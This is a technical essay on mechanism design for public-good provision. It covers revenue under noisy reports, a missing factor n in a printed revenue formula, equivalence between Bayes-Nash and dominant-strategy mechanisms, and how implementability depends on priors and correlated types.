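Flipping each report with probability $\delta$ leaves the limits on the extra charge for a yes unchanged, but it makes participation less attractive to low types, because the planner may receive their honest no as a yes.

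Under the payments that maximise revenue without noise, such a flip makes a low type pay $\frac{b+1}{2}\Delta_i$ more on average. It also raises the chance of building by $\Delta_i$, which is worth $\frac{b-1}{2}\Delta_i$ to the low type, so the flip leaves that type worse off by $\Delta_i$. Since the flip happens with probability $\delta$, the planner must lower the low type's expected payment by $\delta\Delta_i$ to keep it in the scheme.

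The planner cannot do this by reducing only the charge for a no. The extra charge for a yes is already at its upper limit, so high types would start saying no. Both charges must therefore fall by $\delta\Delta_i$. Over all agents, revenue falls by $\delta\sum_i\Delta_i=2\delta\,\mathbb E[f\sum_i x_i]$, which leaves

$$R_\delta[f]=(1-2\delta)\,\mathbb E\Big[f\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big]-n\,\frac{1-b}{2}\,\mathbb E[f].$$

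For the rule that builds at exactly two yeses, with $b=1$ and $\delta=1/4$, both charges fall by $1/16$. The resident pays $3/16$ on average when the planner receives a yes and gets a rebate of $1/16$ when the planner receives a no. A low type who says no gets the rebate three quarters of the time and pays the charge a quarter of the time, breaking even on average. Total revenue is $3/16$, half of what the planner could collect without noise.

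If the planner kept the original charges of 0 and $1/4$, honesty would still be optimal for participants. But low types would stay out, because they would pay $1/16$ on average for a bridge they do not value. Pourbabaee and Echenique show that lowering the noise never causes this problem, since a mechanism that satisfies both honesty and participation at one noise level also satisfies them at every lower level.

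The planner in this model can find charges that offset the noise as long as $\delta$ is not $1/2$. Each type's expected payment is a known mixture of the charge for a received yes and the charge for a received no, which gives two equations in two unknowns with exactly one solution. The problem is harder with a continuum of types. *Public Good Provision under Locally Private Signals* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Awan, 2026) shows that the payments must then solve an integral equation. If the noisy signals are informative enough, in a sense called completeness, the equation has at most one solution, but whether it has any depends on a separate condition.

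### The missing factor

The January 2023 and May 2024 preprints by Pourbabaee and Echenique omit the factor $n$ from the second term of the revenue formula, which they print as $\frac{1-b}{2}\mathbb E[f]$. Their appendix gives the correct expected payment for each agent, but they drop the factor when they add up the payments.

The rule that always builds provides a simple check on the corrected formula. The good is worth $-(1-b)/2$ to a low type, so the planner must pay each low type $(1-b)/2$ to take part. Reports do not affect the decision, so residents must receive the same payment on average whether they report yes or no, and the planner must pay high types this amount too. The total cost is $n(1-b)/2$, which matches the corrected formula. With 100 residents and $b=0$, the planner must pay out 50, whereas the printed formula gives $1/2$.

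The error can also make a deficit look like a surplus. If the town builds when exactly two of three residents say yes and $b=0$, the printed formula gives revenue of $3/16$ instead of a loss of $3/16$. Readers who take the formula from Pourbabaee and Echenique's 2025 journal version may want to check whether it includes the factor.

### Majority rule in large groups

The missing factor matters most for large groups. Pourbabaee and Echenique conclude that majority rule raises the most revenue as the number of agents grows. Under majority rule, the first term of the formula is about $0.4\,(1-2\delta)\sqrt n$, and the second is proportional to $n$. If the second term were constant, it would soon become negligible as $n$ grew.

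For $b=1$, the second term is zero and the conclusion is correct for a group of any size. Revenue is then $(1-2\delta)\,\mathbb E[f\sum_i x_i]$, and the planner maximises it by building whenever the sum of the types is nonnegative. For any fixed $b$ below 1, majority rule loses money once the group is large enough, and the loss grows in proportion to $n$. The table shows the maximum revenue from majority rule without noise. For $b=0.9$, the good is worth 0.95 to a high type and $-0.05$ to a low type.

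| Residents | Revenue for $b=1$ | Revenue for $b=0.9$ | Printed formula for $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4.02 | 1.49 | 3.99 |
| 1,001 | 12.63 | −12.40 | 12.60 |
| 10,001 | 39.90 | −210.13 | 39.87 |

Even a mild dislike of the good among low types is therefore enough to make their compensation exceed what high types pay. With $b=0.9$, majority rule starts to lose money at about 255 residents. When the planner builds, it must compensate every low type but cannot charge high types much more than low types, because a single vote rarely changes the decision.

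The corrected formula also shows which rule raises the most. The planner should build only if the sum of the types is at least $n(1-b)/(2(1-2\delta))$, or equivalently if the share of yeses is at least

$$\frac12+\frac{1-b}{4(1-2\delta)}.$$

Without noise, the required share of high types is 52.5% for $b=0.9$ and 75% for $b=0$. In the preprints, the required sum does not grow with $n$, so the required share approaches one half. Restoring the factor makes the required share the same for every group size. But in a large group the actual share of high types is almost always close to one half, so the town rarely builds. With 1,001 residents and $b=0.9$, the best rule raises only about 0.8, while majority rule loses 12.40.

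Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Awan find the same pattern in a more general model of noisy reports. The maximum revenue grows in proportion to $n$ if the lowest possible value of the good is positive, grows like $\sqrt n$ if it is zero, and becomes exponentially small if it is negative. With two types, the lowest value is $(b-1)/2$, which is zero when $b=1$ and negative when $b<1$. In the original bridge example, the lowest value is 20, so the maximum revenue grows in proportion to $n$, since the planner could always build the bridge and charge everyone 20.

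This limits the scope of the preprints' two main theorems, which describe the best rules for a planner who must raise revenue of order $\sqrt n$ from a large group. The theorems are unaffected when $b=1$. For a fixed $b$ below 1, no rule raises that much revenue once the group is large enough, so there is no rule for the theorems to describe.

### Residents who are unsure of their own preferences

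The factor also changes the conclusion in Pourbabaee and Echenique's other model of noise, where each resident's signal about their own type is wrong with probability $\delta$. The same two constraints hold with equality at the maximum. With the expected values after a low and a high signal in place of the true values, adding up the payments gives

$$(1-2\delta)\,\mathbb E\Big[f\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big]+n\left(\frac{b-1}{2}+\delta\right)\mathbb E[f].$$

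The preprint again omits the factor $n$. With it restored, noise can increase revenue. One example is the rule that builds at exactly two yeses, with $b=1$ and $\delta=1/4$. The bridge is worth $1/4$ to a resident with a low signal and $3/4$ to one with a high signal. A resident who says no has a $1/4$ chance of getting the bridge and can pay $1/16$. Saying yes adds $1/4$ to that chance, so the resident can pay $3/16$ more, for a total of $1/4$. The average payment is $5/32$ per resident, and total revenue is $15/32$, compared with $12/32$ when residents know their own types. The printed formula gives $9/32$, which would mean that noise reduces revenue.

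Revenue rises because the signals bring the two values closer together. A high-signal resident gains less by saying no and paying the low price, so the planner must leave that resident a surplus of only $1/8$ instead of $1/4$. This reduction in surplus outweighs the fall in the total value of the bridge. For any rule that treats all residents alike, noise of this kind raises revenue if the chance of building after a no is more than a third of the chance after a yes. In a large town under majority rule, the two chances are almost equal, so the planner collects more when residents know less about their own values.

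## What the weaker condition adds to what a planner can achieve

Of the 16 rules that treat three residents alike, 11 are marginally monotone but only 5 are monotone. A planner who requires honesty only in Bayes-Nash equilibrium can therefore choose from six more rules. These extra rules are useful only if they benefit the residents or the planner in a way that monotone rules cannot.

If types are independent and one-dimensional and utility is linear in the type, each extra rule that the weaker condition allows can be replaced by a monotone rule, usually a lottery, that gives every type the same expected utility and the planner the same expected revenue. The two rules can still make different decisions in individual cases.

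### Mechanisms with the same average results

Manelli and Vincent proved the first theorem of this kind, for auctions, in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (2010). They showed that a dominant-strategy mechanism can match any Bayes-Nash mechanism in each type's interim probability of trade and average payment, though its decisions may differ in individual cases. Earlier work had required the same decision in every case. Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein showed in 1992 that this is generally impossible unless the original rule is already monotone.

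In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013), Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended the result to any finite set of alternatives. In their model, alternative $k$ is worth $a_i^k x_i+c_i^k$ to agent $i$, where $x_i$ is the agent's type and $a_i^k\ge 0$. This covers auctions, public goods and trade between a buyer and a seller. They call two mechanisms equivalent if both give every type of every agent the same interim expected utility and produce the same expected social surplus (the total value of the outcome to the agents). Expected payments are then also equal, so the planner does not need to add money. They prove that every Bayes-Nash incentive compatible mechanism in this model has an equivalent dominant-strategy one.

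Gershkov and colleagues also show that if agents are willing to take part in the original mechanism when they know only their own types, the planner can choose the replacement's payments so that nobody wants to withdraw after learning the others' reports.

### Why the rule with the smallest sum of squares is monotone

The proof is simplest for a yes-or-no decision with two equally likely types. Take any marginally monotone rule $f$, and consider all rules, including lotteries, that give every agent the same interim probabilities as $f$. Let $g$ be the one with the smallest average square, $\mathbb E[g(x)^2]$. It exists because the set of these rules is closed and bounded.

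Suppose $g$ were not monotone. Then for some agent $i$ and some combination $y$ of the others' reports, a yes would lower the chance of building, so $g(+1,y)<g(-1,y)$. But on average a yes does not lower agent $i$'s chance, so there must be another combination $z$ for which a yes raises it, with $g(+1,z)>g(-1,z)$. Now change four probabilities by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

| Agent $i$'s report | Change if the others report $y$ | Change if the others report $z$ |
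|---|---|---|
| yes | $+\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ |
| no | $-\varepsilon$ | $+\varepsilon$ |

Agent $i$'s interim probabilities stay the same because the changes in each row cancel. Every other agent's interim probabilities also stay the same, because the other agents' reports are fixed within each column and the changes in each column cancel. But the two probabilities in each column have moved closer together, which lowers the sum of their squares. For example, replacing 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.3 and 0.5 lowers the sum from 0.40 to 0.34. The lower sum contradicts the choice of $g$, so $g$ is monotone.

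The idea comes from *Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues, 1991), a pure mathematics paper related to tomography, which reconstructs an object from its projections. With more than two alternatives, Gershkov and colleagues minimise the expected value of $\sum_i v_i(x)^2$, where $v_i(x)=\sum_k a_i^k f^k(x)$ and $f^k(x)$ is the probability of alternative $k$. Here $v_i$ takes the place of the probability of building, because it is the rate at which the value of the outcome rises with agent $i$'s type. They also hold the overall probability of each alternative fixed, which preserves the expected surplus. They extend the argument to continuous types by taking finer and finer grids, and to other distributions by replacing each type with its rank.

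Suitable payments follow from those of the original mechanism. Dividing the difference between two neighbouring types' average payments by the difference between their interim probabilities gives a price per unit of added probability. Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility ensures that this price lies between the two types' values. The new mechanism charges the same price per unit whatever the others report. Since the new rule never lowers the probability when the type rises, these charges satisfy the dominant-strategy bounds.

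### A replacement for "exactly two of three"

In the earlier example, the town builds a bridge when exactly two of three residents say yes, and the bridge is worth 1 to a high type and 0 to a low type. Among rules with the same interim probabilities, the one with the smallest average squared probability of building is to build with probability $m/4$ when $m$ residents say yes.

| Number of yeses | How often this happens | Old rule | Chance of building under the new rule |
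|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | does not build | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | does not build | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | builds | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | does not build | 3/4 |

The Fourier coefficients show why this is the minimum. The interim probabilities determine the constant term and the degree-1 coefficients, but leave the others free. The average square of a rule equals the sum of its squared coefficients, so it is smallest when all the free coefficients are zero. What remains of the old rule is

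$$\frac38+\frac18(x_1+x_2+x_3)=\frac m4,$$

since the sum of the types is $2m-3$. The average square falls from $3/8$ to $3/16$.

Suppose the planner charges $1/4$ for each yes. A yes raises the chance of building by $1/4$, whatever the others report. That increase is worth $1/4$ to a high type and nothing to a low type, so neither can gain by lying. High types are indifferent at this charge, but any charge strictly between 0 and $1/4$ makes honesty strictly best for both types.

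The average results match those of the old rule with its highest possible payments:

- The chance of building is $1/2$ after a yes and $1/4$ after a no, and $3/8$ overall.
- The expected surplus is $3/4$. Under the old rule, two residents benefit whenever the town builds, which gives $2\times 3/8$. Under the new rule, it is the average of $m\times m/4$.
- Expected revenue is $3/8$, because on average one and a half residents pay $1/4$ each.

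The other five extra rules have similar replacements.

| The old rule builds when the number of yeses is | Chance of building under the new rule |
|---|---|
| 0, 2 or 3 | $(m+1)/4$ |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 |
| 0 or 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 or 2 | 3/4 |
| 0 or 3 | 1/4 |

Four of these replacements ignore the reports altogether. As far as average results go, the planner could toss a weighted coin without asking anyone.

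Dropping the higher Fourier terms works only if the remaining expression stays between 0 and 1. For majority rule, the remaining expression would give a probability of $5/4$ when all three residents say yes. Majority rule is already monotone, so it needs no replacement, and no other rule has the same interim probabilities.

### When a lottery is unavoidable

No deterministic monotone rule has the same interim probabilities as "exactly two of three". Such a rule would build in three of the eight possible cases, and each resident would say yes in exactly two of those three, for a total of six yeses. But a monotone rule that builds in only three cases must build when all three residents say yes and in two of the three cases where exactly two do. Those three cases contain $3+2+2=7$ yeses.

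The planner can carry out the lottery by drawing a threshold from 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and building if the number of yeses reaches it. With a threshold of 4, the town never builds. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, prove that every monotone lottery is, like this one, a random choice among deterministic monotone rules that can be ranked from strict to lenient, so that each rule builds whenever a stricter one does.

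This form also makes the lottery less of a problem for incentives. Suppose the planner charges 1 to each resident whose yes was decisive, meaning that the town would not have built without it. Honesty is then a dominant strategy even if the residents know the threshold before they report. With the flat charge of $1/4$, the planner must draw the threshold after the reports, since nobody would pay to say yes if they knew the threshold was 4.

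Yang and Yang also show that the equivalence depends on lotteries. With two agents, two alternatives and types drawn from continuous distributions on intervals, a mechanism can have the same interim utilities and expected surplus as a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism only if the two choose the same outcome in essentially every case. Therefore, if a Bayes-Nash mechanism violates monotonicity, every equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism must use a lottery.

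This holds because a deterministic monotone rule for two agents can be described with scores. Each type of each agent gets a score, and the town builds exactly when the two scores add up to more than zero. The expected total score over the cases in which the town builds depends only on the interim probabilities, because each score depends on only one agent's type. The original rule maximises this expected score by building whenever the total is positive and never when it is negative. Any rule with the same interim probabilities has the same expected score, so it must make the same decisions.

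The same argument works for majority rule with three residents, if each yes scores 1 and each no scores $-1$. But in larger groups some monotone rules have no such scores, and the conclusion can fail. Suppose a town of four builds the bridge if residents 1 and 2 both say yes or residents 3 and 4 both do. Another town of four builds it if residents 1 and 3 both say yes or residents 2 and 4 both do. Both rules are deterministic and monotone, and in both towns each resident's chance of getting the bridge is $5/8$ if they say yes and $1/4$ if they say no. Yet when only residents 1 and 2 say yes, the first town builds the bridge and the second does not.

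A planner who does not require implementation in dominant strategies can avoid lotteries. Gutmann and colleagues prove that, with continuous types, any rule that uses lotteries has the same interim probabilities as some deterministic rule. With two agents, however, Yang and Yang's theorem implies that this deterministic rule cannot be monotone unless the original rule was already deterministic and monotone.

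Many planners do not need a lottery. Surplus and revenue are linear in the interim probabilities, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner of the set of possible choices. Yang and Yang show that deterministic monotone rules produce all the corners of this set, so a planner who only wants to maximise surplus or revenue can use such a rule. If the planner must also cover the cost of the project on average, a lottery may help, but a simple one is enough. The town combines the reports into a score, builds for certain if the score is above a high threshold, builds with a fixed probability if it is between a low threshold and the high one, and otherwise does not build.

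### Three alternatives

With two alternatives, preserving interim utilities on an interval of types also preserves the interim probability of each alternative, but with three it may not. In *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011) found a Bayes-Nash mechanism whose interim probabilities no dominant-strategy mechanism fully reproduces. In their first draft, they concluded that equivalence holds only in restrictive settings. In a revision six months later, they distinguished equivalence in interim probabilities from equivalence in interim utilities, and showed that a dominant-strategy mechanism can still preserve interim utilities if the agents and the mechanism are symmetric.

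In a version of the 2013 paper's example, a town with two residents can build a tunnel, a bridge or neither. Each resident is equally likely to be a high or a low type. In the simplest case, a high type values both the tunnel and the bridge more than a low type does, by the same amount, so only the total chance of building something affects incentives.

| Residents' types | Old rule: tunnel | Old rule: bridge | Old total | New rule: tunnel | New rule: bridge | New total |
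|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both low | 5% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| one high, one low | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| both high | 65% | 5% | 70% | 5% | 40% | 45% |

Under the old rule, the total chance averages 30% for a low type and 40% for a high type, so the rule is implementable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. But if the other resident is low, reporting high instead of low cuts the total from 50% to 10%, so no payments can make honest reporting a dominant strategy. The new rule is monotone and has the same average totals and the same overall chances of a tunnel (20%) and a bridge (15%).

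However, the new rule does not preserve each type's chance of a tunnel. A high type's chance falls from 35% to 17.5%. No monotone rule can preserve these chances. A low type's chance of a tunnel averages 5% under the old rule, so the chance of a tunnel with one high and one low type could be at most 10%. A high type's chance of a bridge also averages 5%, so the chance of a bridge in the same case could be at most 10%. The total chance of building in the mixed case would then be at most 20%, and the total with two low types would have to be at least 40% to keep the low type's average at 30%. Reporting high when the other resident is low would again reduce the chance of building.

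The residents have no reason to object to the change, since their expected utilities are the same. But it may matter to the planner. Gershkov and colleagues give the example of a decision that also affects future generations. If the current residents' values are informative about those of future residents, the planner may want to build the tunnel for some types and the bridge for others.

### More complicated preferences

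Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, finds the exact limit of the equivalence for finitely many types and outcomes. He fixes how each type values each outcome and lets everything else vary, including the number of agents, the available alternatives and the independent distributions of types. Equivalence holds in all these environments if and only if the value of outcome $k$ to type $s$ has the form

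$$M(s)\,h(k)+m(s)+c(k).$$

This means that a single number, $M(s)$, must account for all the differences in how types compare outcomes. The condition always holds if there are only two types or only two outcomes, so equivalence holds for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a bridge. With at least three types and three outcomes, almost all preferences violate the condition.

The earlier example with a ferry, a bridge and types A, B and C shows how to check the condition. Compared with type A, type B values the ferry 5 more and the bridge 15 more, while type C values the ferry 15 less and the bridge 5 more. These differences are not proportional, so one number cannot describe them, and equivalence fails in some environment with these types.

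Whitmeyer constructs an example in which it fails, with two agents, three equally likely types and three alternatives. The table gives the first agent's values, and the second agent's values are their negatives.

| Type | Alternative 0 | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A Bayes-Nash mechanism can always choose an alternative with the highest total value, for an expected surplus of $2/3$, while giving the first agent's type 1 an interim expected utility of $1/3$ and every other type zero. No dominant-strategy mechanism with these interim utilities has an expected surplus above $5/9$. Clarke-Groves payments would make honesty dominant under the efficient rule, but they would change at least one type's interim utility. The planner therefore loses surplus only if the original interim utilities must be kept.

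In other cases, the planner loses money whatever the division. Gershkov and colleagues consider a seller with two identical units and two bidders. Each bidder is equally likely to value a first and a second unit at 1 and 1, at 2 and 1, or at 5 and 3. The best Bayes-Nash mechanism raises $191/45$ on average, about half a percent more than the $190/45$ raised by the best dominant-strategy mechanism.

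The same numbers give an example of non-linear utility. Suppose a bidder's type is a single number $y$, equal to 1, 2 or 5, and the bidder values one unit at $y$ and two units at $y^2/6+y/2+4/3$. These formulas give the same values as before, so the incentives and the difference in revenue are also the same. A one-dimensional type is therefore not enough for equivalence if values are not linear in it.

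*Interdependent values* cause a different problem. Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example by Maskin in which two bidders each receive a signal of 1 or 10, with equal probability. Each bidder values the object at their own signal plus twice the other's, so the bidder with the lower signal values it more. Here, the natural counterpart of a dominant strategy is *ex post incentive compatibility*, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others' types are, provided the others are honest.

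| Mechanism | Expected surplus |
|---|---|
| object always goes to the bidder who values it most (not implementable) | 18.75 |
| best Bayes-Nash mechanism | 16.875 |
| best ex post incentive compatible mechanism | 16.5 |

The best Bayes-Nash mechanism gives the object to the bidder with the lower signal three quarters of the time when the signals differ, and leaves it unallocated when both signals are low. Each bidder then wins with probability $3/8$ whatever their signal. An ex post incentive compatible mechanism can match these interim probabilities but not the surplus, because the surplus also depends on the other bidder's signal when a bidder wins, and the interim probabilities average over that signal.

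Equivalence can also fail when types are correlated, because a seller who knows the correlation can use side bets like those in Myerson's example. But Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, show that a seller who knows much less may gain nothing from Bayes-Nash mechanisms. They compare mechanisms by the revenue each guarantees across all distributions consistent with what the seller knows.

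If the seller knows only the average second-highest value, an ordinary second-price auction always raises exactly that amount in expectation. Bachrach and colleagues construct a distribution under which even the best Bayes-Nash mechanism, designed with full knowledge of the distribution, raises no more. So no mechanism in which bidders can safely opt out guarantees more revenue. If the seller instead knows only the average highest value, a second-price auction with a suitably randomised minimum price guarantees the most revenue. Both results hold whether values must be independent and identically distributed or may be correlated in any way.

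### Individual decisions and budgets

Even where equivalence holds, the replacement can defeat the purpose of the original rule. Gershkov and colleagues describe two firms that compete for an innovation, with values independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A regulator gives the innovation to the firm with the higher value, or to neither if the values differ by more than $1/2$. The regulator wants to prevent one firm from gaining an advantage large enough to drive the other out of the market.

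Under this rule, a firm with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ if $v$ is at most $1/2$, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise. In the equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism, each firm wins with this probability regardless of the other's value. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1, the original rule gives the innovation to nobody, but the dominant-strategy mechanism gives it to the stronger firm half the time. The firms' expected utilities are unchanged, but the new mechanism allows the outcome that the original rule was meant to prevent.

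In the town of three residents, the $m/4$ rule gives a different decision from the old rule in $3/8$ of cases. It also leaves a one-in-four chance of no bridge when everybody wants one. A resident who paid $1/4$ for a yes may then regret taking part, because the improved participation guarantee applies only before the lottery. For this rule, the planner can avoid the problem by collecting money only when the town builds and dividing a total charge of 1 equally among those who said yes. This doesn't change any resident's expected payment, whatever the combination of reports.

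A balanced budget can be harder to preserve. Suppose Ana and Ben have independent values $v_1$ and $v_2$ for a free project, uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the town builds when the sum is positive. Leave participation aside. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how to implement efficient rules like this one in Bayes-Nash equilibrium with payments that always add up to zero. Here, Ana pays

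$$\frac{v_1^2-v_2^2}{4},$$

and Ben pays the same amount with the opposite sign. If Ana reports $r$, the town builds with probability $(1+r)/2$, so her expected utility is $v_1(1+r)/2-r^2/4$ plus a constant. This is highest when $r=v_1$, so she reports honestly.

The efficient rule is deterministic and monotone, so by Yang and Yang's theorem every equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism must make the same decisions and therefore use Clarke-Groves payments. Ana receives $v_2$ if the town builds, and whether or not it builds she pays an amount $h_1(v_2)$ that does not depend on her report. Ben's payment has the same form. For the payments to always sum to zero, $h_1(v_2)+h_2(v_1)$ would have to equal $v_1+v_2$ when the town builds and zero when it does not.

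This is impossible even if we consider only values of $1/2$ and $-1/2$. Adding the requirements for two high values and two low values shows that the four amounts $h_1(1/2)$, $h_2(1/2)$, $h_1(-1/2)$ and $h_2(-1/2)$ must sum to 1, but adding the requirements for the two mixed cases shows that they must sum to 0.

The planner can balance the budget only on average. Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $1/6$ is one way to match the original expected payments. The planner then collects $1/3$ whenever the town does not build, but pays out $5/3$ if both residents value the project at 1.

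## What marginal monotonicity assumes about beliefs

The results on replacing one mechanism with another all assume a known prior. We can check monotonicity from the rule alone, but marginal monotonicity concerns an average weighted by the prior, so it depends on both the rule and the prior. The same rule may satisfy marginal monotonicity in one town and violate it in another where more people want the bridge.

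### One rule, many priors

Take the rule that builds when exactly two of three residents say yes, with values of 1 and 0. Suppose each resident wants the bridge with probability $p$, independently of the others. After a yes, the town builds if exactly one of the other two says yes, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. After a no, it builds if both do, which has probability $p^2$. The difference is

$$\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)=2p(1-p)-p^2=p(2-3p).$$

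The rule is therefore implementable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium only if $p$ is at most $2/3$. If $p=0.8$, a resident who wants the bridge gets it with probability 0.64 if they report no and 0.32 if they report yes, so no payments can make both types report honestly.

The table gives the same calculation for all six rules that are not monotone but are marginally monotone at equal odds, and for one rule that is not marginally monotone at equal odds. Throughout, $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

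| The town builds if the number of yeses is | Effect of a yes on the chance of building | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $p(2-3p)$ | $p\le 2/3$ |
| 0, 2 or 3 | $(1-p)(3p-1)$ | $p\ge 1/3$ |
| 1 or 2 | $1-2p$ | $p\le 1/2$ |
| 0 or 3 | $2p-1$ | $p\ge 1/2$ |
| 0 or 2 | $-(1-2p)^2$ | $p=1/2$ |
| 1 or 3 | $(1-2p)^2$ | always |
| 1 | $(1-p)(1-3p)$ | $p\le 1/3$ |

Three of the six rules stop being implementable if $p$ moves even slightly away from $1/2$ in the wrong direction. The rule that builds at zero or two yeses stops being implementable if $p$ moves in either direction. The rule that builds at exactly one yes is not implementable at $p = 1/2$, but becomes implementable once the bridge is unpopular enough.

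In a footnote, Pourbabaee and Echenique suggest that uneven probabilities only require rescaling the residents' values and the size of the public good. That cannot be right for implementability, because rescaling doesn't change the rule's pattern of decisions. "Exactly two of three" would still pass at equal odds, even though no payments implement it when $p=0.8$.

The payments can be more sensitive to the prior than the rule is. When $p = 1/2$, the planner can charge up to $1/4$ for a yes under "exactly two of three". If she charges that much, high types are honest only when $p$ is between $1/6$ and $1/2$, so they lie if the bridge is even slightly more popular than she thought. A charge of $1/8$ keeps them honest for $p$ between about 0.07 and 0.60. If she charges nothing, they are honest for every $p$ up to $2/3$, and low types have no reason to lie either. The planner therefore needs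 to know less about the prior if she gives up revenue.

### Rules that pass for every prior

Suppose the planner wants a rule that she can implement whatever the prior turns out to be. Monotone rules qualify, but no others do. To see why, take a yes-or-no rule that is not monotone, so that for some agent $i$ and some combination $y$ of the others' types, a yes stops the town from building. Now choose a prior that concentrates on $y$: each of the other $n-1$ agents independently has the type listed in $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The others' types are then exactly $y$ with probability $\pi=(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$. In that case a yes lowers the chance of building by 1, and in every other case it raises it by at most 1, so

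$$\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\;\le\;-\pi+(1-\pi)=1-2\pi.$$

If $\pi$ exceeds $1/2$, this is negative and the rule fails. The prior does not have to be extreme, because any $\varepsilon$ below 0.29 is small enough with three residents, and any $\varepsilon$ below 0.07 is small enough with ten.

Dasgupta and colleagues had a similar result for a mechanism whose payments stay the same under every prior. The argument above is slightly stronger because it lets the planner choose new payments for each prior. Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, calls a rule that meets this weaker requirement "strongly Bayesian implementable". For a yes-or-no decision with independent types, letting payments vary with the prior does not make any more rules implementable.

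The freedom does matter for the budget. In the example of Ana and Ben's free project, payments of $(v_1^2-v_2^2)/4$ balanced the budget and made honesty best on average when values were uniform between $-1$ and 1. Suppose Ana instead believes that Ben's value is uniform between 0 and 1. She then expects the town to build even if she reports zero, the report that minimises her payment. If her true value is $1/2$, she saves $1/16$ by reporting zero. The planner could still balance the budget and make honesty best under the new prior, but only with different payments.

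Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies this conflict. He calls it well known that honesty is an equilibrium under every prior only if it is a dominant strategy. He cites Ledyard (1978), *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, among the works that proposed requiring honesty to be an equilibrium under every prior, but he considers this too strong for a public good. In his model, a common shock, such as a recession, affects how much everyone wants the good, and given the shock, the residents' values are independent and have the same distribution. He therefore requires honesty to be an equilibrium only under priors of this kind. Even then, with more than two residents, no mechanism that treats them alike can both implement the efficient rule and always balance the budget, though the imbalance can be small in a large town.

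Hellwig leaves open whether honesty under all these priors already implies honesty as a dominant strategy. The rule that builds at one or three yeses shows that it does not. Let values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a resident count as a yes if they report at least $1/2$. If a yes makes the town build, the resident pays $1/2$, and if it stops the town from building, the resident receives $1/2$. For a resident with value $v$, the average gain from saying yes instead of no is

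$$\left(v-\tfrac12\right)(1-2p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the chance that each of the others says yes. Honesty is therefore best for every $p$, and also for a resident who is unsure of $p$. Yet the rule is not monotone, so no payments make honesty a dominant strategy. A resident who wants the bridge and knows that exactly one other resident has said yes would say no.

This does not contradict the proof, which uses priors that differ between residents. If one resident says yes with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, a yes from the third lowers the chance of building by 0.36. A planner who knows that all residents are equally likely to say yes can thus implement some non-monotone rules without knowing how likely that is.

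In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) drop the assumption that an agent's value determines the agent's beliefs. A type specifies both what the outcomes are worth to an agent and what the agent believes about the others' values and beliefs. They find that, when utility is quasi-linear and payments are unrestricted, the planner can implement a rule for every such collection of types exactly when some payments make the rule ex post incentive compatible. This equivalence can fail if the budget must balance. If each agent's values depend only on their own information, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as the dominant-strategy requirement.

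The motivation for requiring implementation under all beliefs came from Robert Wilson, who argued in 1987 that game theory assumes too much common knowledge, for instance of one agent's probability assessments about another. Bergemann and Morris note in their survey, *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), that practitioners often prefer simple mechanisms because the theoretically optimal ones depend on details that nobody knows. Requiring implementation under all beliefs is one way to explain this preference within the theory. It also gives a planner a reason to insist on monotonicity even where the weaker condition would be enough under a known prior.

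### Side bets on correlated types

If types are correlated, marginal monotonicity is no longer necessary. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how a planner can use correlation to implement rules that no payments would implement if types were independent.

Suppose the town builds the bridge only if neither of two residents wants it, and each resident values the bridge at 1 if they want it and 0 otherwise. If types are independent, saying yes reduces the chance of building to zero, so the rule fails marginal monotonicity under any prior in which the other resident might say no. Now suppose that each resident is equally likely to want the bridge or not, but the two types agree with probability $3/4$. A resident who wants the bridge gets nothing by being honest. By saying no, they get the bridge whenever the other resident does not want it, which has probability $1/4$, so they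 gain $1/4$ from lying.

The planner can cancel this gain with a bet on whether the reports match. Each resident receives $1/8$ if they do and pays $3/8$ if they differ. An honest resident expects a match with probability $3/4$, so the bet is worth

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac38=0.$$

A resident who lies expects a match with probability only $1/4$, so the bet is worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac38=-\tfrac14.$$

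| Resident's value and report | Average value from the bridge | Average result of the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, says yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, says no | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0, says no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, says yes | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Nobody gains by lying, and a slightly larger bet makes honesty strictly best for both types. The earlier proof that marginal monotonicity is necessary does not apply here, because the two types expect different payments from the same report, so the payments do not cancel.

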